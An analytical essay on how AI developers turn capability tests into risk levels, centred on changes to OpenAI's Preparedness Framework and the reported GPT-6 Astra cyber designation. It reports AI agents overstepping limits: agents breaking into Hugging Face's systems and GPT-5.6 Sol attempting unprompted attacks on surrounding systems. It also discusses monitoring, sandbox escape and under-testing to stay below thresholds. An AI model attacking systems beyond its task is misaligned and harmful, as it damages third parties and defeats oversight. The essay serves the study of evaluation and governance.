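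Another objection is that a smooth score may not measure what people need. An answer of 9,214 instead of 1,214 has one wrong digit but is off by 8,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that on a word-unscrambling task, the count of wrong tokens correlates poorly with the share of fully correct answers. A developer could therefore track wrong tokens closely and still be unable to predict how many answers will be fully correct.

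*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats a claim of sudden ability as stronger if the jump still appears under a different scoring method. It also recommends looking inside the model for measures that change before the visible jump, since these could give a warning when partial scores don't.

Two models trained in the same way may perform differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random starting conditions, and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. The results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous score. An average over these models would describe few of them well, and a developer that tested only one couldn't assume that the next would fall into the same cluster.

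## Risk levels set by a few severe harms

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will respond if tests find a dangerous ability. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a developer typically identifies the catastrophes its models might contribute to, tests for the abilities that would make them possible, and commits to certain safeguards at each level of ability. Some levels are red lines, at which the developer must pause until it can make the system safe.

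Under a framework of this kind, the developer merges categories and grades by reducing many test results to one level for each of a few severe risks, then acts on those levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful case because the company has changed the categories and the levels, and its models have since reached both of the levels it kept.

### Four categories and four levels

The categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI planned to grade every model twice in each category, before and after adding mitigations.

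If a model reached High before mitigation, OpenAI would harden its security to prevent theft of the model. It would deploy the model only if the level after mitigation was Medium or below, and continue developing it only if that level was High or below. If a model reached Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model wouldn't start a Critical-level task without explicit instructions.

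A single category was enough to trigger any of these steps. The document didn't define an overall grade, but its rules had the same effect as the worst-category rule in some public benchmarks. OpenAI reasoned that abilities may not improve at the same rate in every area, so waiting until all of them had risen would be less safe.

If mitigations never raise the level, a category can have ten different pairs of levels. These lead to only six sets of actions.

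| Before mitigation | After mitigation | What OpenAI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | Low or Medium | Develop and deploy |
| High | Low or Medium | Harden security, develop and deploy |
| High | High | Harden security and develop, but not deploy |
| Critical | Low or Medium | Harden security, obtain evidence of alignment, develop and deploy |
| Critical | High | Harden security, obtain evidence of alignment and develop, but not deploy |
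| Critical | Critical | Stop all development except safety work |

Under these rules, Low and Medium always lead to the same actions, so merging them changes no decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) omits both terms on the grounds that they had played no operational role.

OpenAI's lower risk levels were also meant to give early warning. In cybersecurity, for example, a model was rated Medium if it more than doubled the speed of key parts of an attack. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, so a forecast replaces the warning that the Medium level gave. OpenAI's staff can make that forecast because they see the test scores. An outsider who sees only the levels can't tell whether a model has just become useful to attackers or is of no use to them.

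### Two levels, with actions that differ by category

In the 2025 version of the framework, High means a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks three categories, and the same level can require different actions in each.

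| Category | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Secure the model; add misuse safeguards before external deployment | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Secure the model | The same |

If a report gave only a model's highest risk level, OpenAI could therefore tell whether the model's development must halt, but not which safeguards a model at High needs.

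OpenAI also stopped grading the mitigated model. An internal advisory group now reads a separate report on the safeguards and judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI reasonably calls the earlier practice of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed, since a model that refuses during a test may still comply after a jailbreak. But the group's judgment has replaced the fixed limit that the 2023 rule set on the remaining risk.

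Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The policy changed less than this suggests, because the old limit applied to risk after mitigation, while the new level describes the model's ability before safeguards. OpenAI could release a model with High ability and effective safeguards under either policy.

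### Distinctions that used to trigger an action

Other changes in 2025 did remove distinctions that could have stopped a release. The 2023 document gives the example of a model rated High in persuasion, meaning about as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country. OpenAI would have withheld the model until mitigations brought it down to Medium, and tightened security against groups such as foreign disinformation teams. Under the 2025 version, no result on persuasion can delay a release. Fortune reported that OpenAI relies instead on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

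OpenAI's reason is that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. This is plausible for the lower levels. But under OpenAI's 2023 levels, a model rated Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and OpenAI called such a model a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. It isn't obvious that the damage would stay below hundreds of billions of dollars.

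OpenAI split model autonomy into three categories. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and moved two other abilities to a research list: acting for long periods without human direction, and surviving and replicating without human help. This refined the old category by separating abilities that call for different tests, but it also removed a trigger for stopping development. In 2023, a model that could survive and replicate on the internet was at Critical, and OpenAI would have stopped developing it if mitigations couldn't reduce the risk. Under the 2025 research list, OpenAI would respond by making replication a tracked category, and would still have to set its thresholds and safeguards.

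OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research list. It explained that nuclear weapons development can't be fully studied without classified information, and that physical barriers such as access to fissile material remain high. One of its five criteria for tracking a risk is that evaluators can measure the relevant ability. That makes sense for a system built on thresholds, but being hard to test doesn't make an ability less dangerous.

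OpenAI also changed what some levels mean. The next table compares how the two versions treat a model that has only one dangerous ability.

| Ability | 2023 level | 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Enables anyone at all to create a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Enables an expert to create a new but not highly dangerous biological threat | High | None |
| Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, but not in all software, without human help | High | Critical |
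| Survives and replicates with minimal human instruction | Critical | Research list |
| Persuades as effectively as a country-wide change agent | High | None |

In the first row, the 2025 version merges help for complete beginners with help for people who have basic technical training. OpenAI would once have stopped developing a model that gave complete beginners such help, unless it could reduce the risk to High. OpenAI now needs safeguards before releasing such a model. The change in the third row makes the rule stricter. A reader who compares levels from the two versions could mistake a change of definition for a change in the models.

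### GPT-6 Astra and the gap between High and Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that success on hacking challenges had already risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. The risk levels didn't reflect this improvement, but OpenAI was already planning as if each new model could reach High.

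On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical risk level for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, although it hadn't yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with software tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In practice, "might be Critical" therefore served as a third level with its own actions.

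OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation official on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in the browser engine V8. Astra found and used two unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

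The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back a larger run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. By the time it named Astra Critical, it had also judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. OpenAI's staff therefore learned little from the final designation that they hadn't already acted on, but outsiders learned much more.

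An intermediate level would also have been more useful to outsiders. Once one model had been rated High, no later model could be rated higher unless it reached Critical. A level for models that can find serious flaws in some well-protected systems, but only with expert guidance, might have prompted a hospital or an electricity company to speed up its repairs before August. OpenAI could have given the same warning by regularly publishing comparable test scores. AISI's count of completed attack steps showed progress in a similar way before any model finished the attack.

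OpenAI itself might also have had some use for another level. It strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. It may have done so because the models were becoming more capable, in which case the High level grouped together models that needed different protection. But if it was only getting better at building safeguards, a finer scale wouldn't have changed what it did.

### Ability, safeguards and behavior

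The Critical level describes what Astra can do, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release the model. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra complied about a fifth as often. But if both models received the same requests, and each success with Astra did more than about 4.8 times as much harm as one with Sol, Astra would still do more harm in total. Other layers of protection would reduce the harm from both models.

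OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems unprompted, as its agents had done in July. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A single risk grade would combine ability, refusals and unprompted behavior, even though a poor result on each needs a different fix.

The release also involved more than one yes-or-no decision. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that such limits also prevent some legitimate work on repairing vulnerabilities. A security company deciding whether to buy access would need to know both what the model can do and how often the safeguards block legitimate work.

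### Changes after August 2026

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI found that Astra might have reached that level, the update was still in progress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI planned for the updated framework to cover both training and deployment more fully.

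By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows less about how the model will behave, and more on the model's alignment once the model has wider access. The same test result can therefore lead to different actions at different stages. A model that sometimes ignores its limits may be acceptable in a sandbox without internet access, but not on a customer's computer.

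OpenAI has also proposed thresholds that the whole industry would share. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the main measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word or part of a word that actually comes next, its perplexity over $N$ of them is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Lower is better. A model that gives every correct continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

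OpenAI would use one measure of general ability for all hazards, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor the model. A general measure is reasonable there, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. But it would be a poor guide to biological risk, since two models could predict text equally well even if one developer had removed dangerous biology from the training data.

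InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

### Choosing which categories to keep apart

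Gekker and colleagues recommend starting with the decision, then identifying the threat, the ability behind it, and finally a threshold. In their example of an official worried about attacks on critical infrastructure, the likely attackers are software developers who work there. They can already program and know the systems, so help with either would add little, but they may not know how to move between computers on the network undetected. The official therefore sets the threshold at code that can do this with a high probability of escaping standard security products.

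Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure, to correspond closely to the threat, and to be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. The last condition is hard to meet for the most severe levels. OpenAI defines Critical using "many" hardened systems without giving a number, and it took more than three weeks to move from a possible to a definite classification of Astra.

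The same route can be used to decide which categories to merge:

1. List the actions under consideration and who would take each one.
2. For each action, list the harms serious enough to change it and the ability on which each harm depends.
3. Set the result at which the best action changes.
4. Report separately any category that can rule out an action by itself, and merge those that can never change one.

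Let $a(x)$ be the best action when the results are $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and let $x_{-i}$ be all the results except the one for category $i$. The risk in category $i$ is a governing risk for action $b$ if $b$ is sometimes best, but category $i$ has some result $r$ that rules it out whatever the others are:

$$a(r, x_{-i}) \neq b \quad \text{for every } x_{-i}.$$

Suppose a developer can release a model to everyone, release it only to vetted users, or hold it back. The developer tests the model for four abilities: helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, working for long periods without supervision, and writing spam.

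| Results | Best action |
|---|---|
| Biology, with or without anything else | Hold |
| Cyberattacks and unsupervised work, no biology | Hold |
| Cyberattacks, no unsupervised work, no biology | Vetted users only |
| No biology and no cyberattacks | Release to everyone |

Biology risk rules out both kinds of release, while cyberattack risk rules out only release to everyone, so each needs its own result. The spam result never changes the action, so the developer can leave it out of the report for this decision.

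### Results that matter only together

In this example, a developer can release a model to everyone if it can work unsupervised but has none of the other abilities. If the model can also carry out cyberattacks, its ability to work unsupervised rules out releasing it to vetted users, so unsupervised work is a governing risk for that limited release by the definition above. A developer who judged each ability alone might miss this and mistakenly merge unsupervised work with spam as "other findings".

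Suppose that, among models that can carry out cyberattacks but can't help with biological weapons, 20% can work unsupervised and, independently, half can write spam. Holding a model costs 10. Releasing it to vetted users costs 100 if it can work unsupervised and 2 if it can't. With separate results for the two abilities, the developer holds only the models that can work unsupervised, at an average cost of $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.6$. If the results are merged into "other findings", the developer releases only the 40% of models that have neither ability and holds the rest, at an average cost of $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 10 = 6.8$. The decision loss is 3.2, all from holding models whose only other ability is writing spam.

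Developers should therefore check combinations of categories before merging anything. Twelve categories have 66 pairs, which a committee could review in a day or two. OpenAI already has a rule of this kind. A model that can work for long periods without direction requires an extra report on misalignment safeguards only if it is also at High or Critical in a tracked category.

Small harms can also add up. If a model has six minor problems, each with an expected loss of 2, releasing it has a total expected loss of 12. If holding it has an expected loss of 10, the six problems together justify holding it, even though no single one does. The developer can make this decision without six separate results by merging the problems into one estimate of their total expected loss and giving that total its own threshold.

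### Harms that nobody listed

A list of severe harms is bound to leave some out. The 2023 framework had a row for "unknown unknowns" and a process for finding new risks, which could lead to new categories. But nobody can test for a harm they haven't thought of, so an empty row mostly means that the search hasn't found anything yet.

Developers can also misjudge where a known harm will arise. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on employees' use of its strongest models and on certain training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Not every other run in which models used tools was monitored. Afterward, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

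The best protection against an incomplete list of harms is to keep the full test results, including the model's actions and each test's labels, along with the short verdict. Researchers can then regroup old results when they recognize a new harm. This won't help if the original tests couldn't have revealed the relevant ability, so developers also need some open-ended testing that isn't tied to the current categories.

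### Readers with different decisions

A category that can't change the developer's decision may still change somebody else's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law. It has risk tiers for cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, but the harmful manipulation tiers bring it close to being a separate category again in the document for regulators.

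It is reasonable to use two sets of categories for two sets of decisions, provided that evaluators can produce both from the same test results. A regulator considering rules on political manipulation could then see the relevant tests even if those tests had no effect on the release decision. Publishing everything would be unwise, because detailed results on weapons or unpatched software flaws could help attackers. An independent auditor could examine those results in private and confirm that the published risk levels follow from them.

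A developer's response to a risk level can depend on facts outside the evaluation. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two models at the same level can therefore receive different safeguards, and readers can't tell why from the level alone.

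### Models just below a threshold

A developer has an incentive to keep a model just below a threshold, because crossing it brings delays and costs. It could do this by making the model safer, but also by testing it less thoroughly or choosing a favorable measure. The incentive is stronger if the developer also interprets the result. At OpenAI, company leaders appoint the advisory group, make the final decision on release and can act without the group's advice, although the board can reverse their decision.

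One remedy is to act before the measured score reaches the threshold. Suppose High begins at a true score of 50% and the measurement has a standard error of 5 points. If a model scores 45%, and the developer had no other reason to expect a high or low score, there is about a 16% chance that the true score is above 50%. If holding the model causes a loss of 10 and releasing one that is over the threshold causes a loss of 100, the developer should hold whenever that chance is above 10%. It should therefore treat the model as High if it scores above about 43.6%.

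The margin should be wider if the tests probably underestimate the model. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A developer can still aim just below the new cutoff, so the margin doesn't remove the incentive. Publishing the score, its uncertainty and the effort that went into the test would make this easier to notice, particularly if several models in a row scored just below the cutoff.
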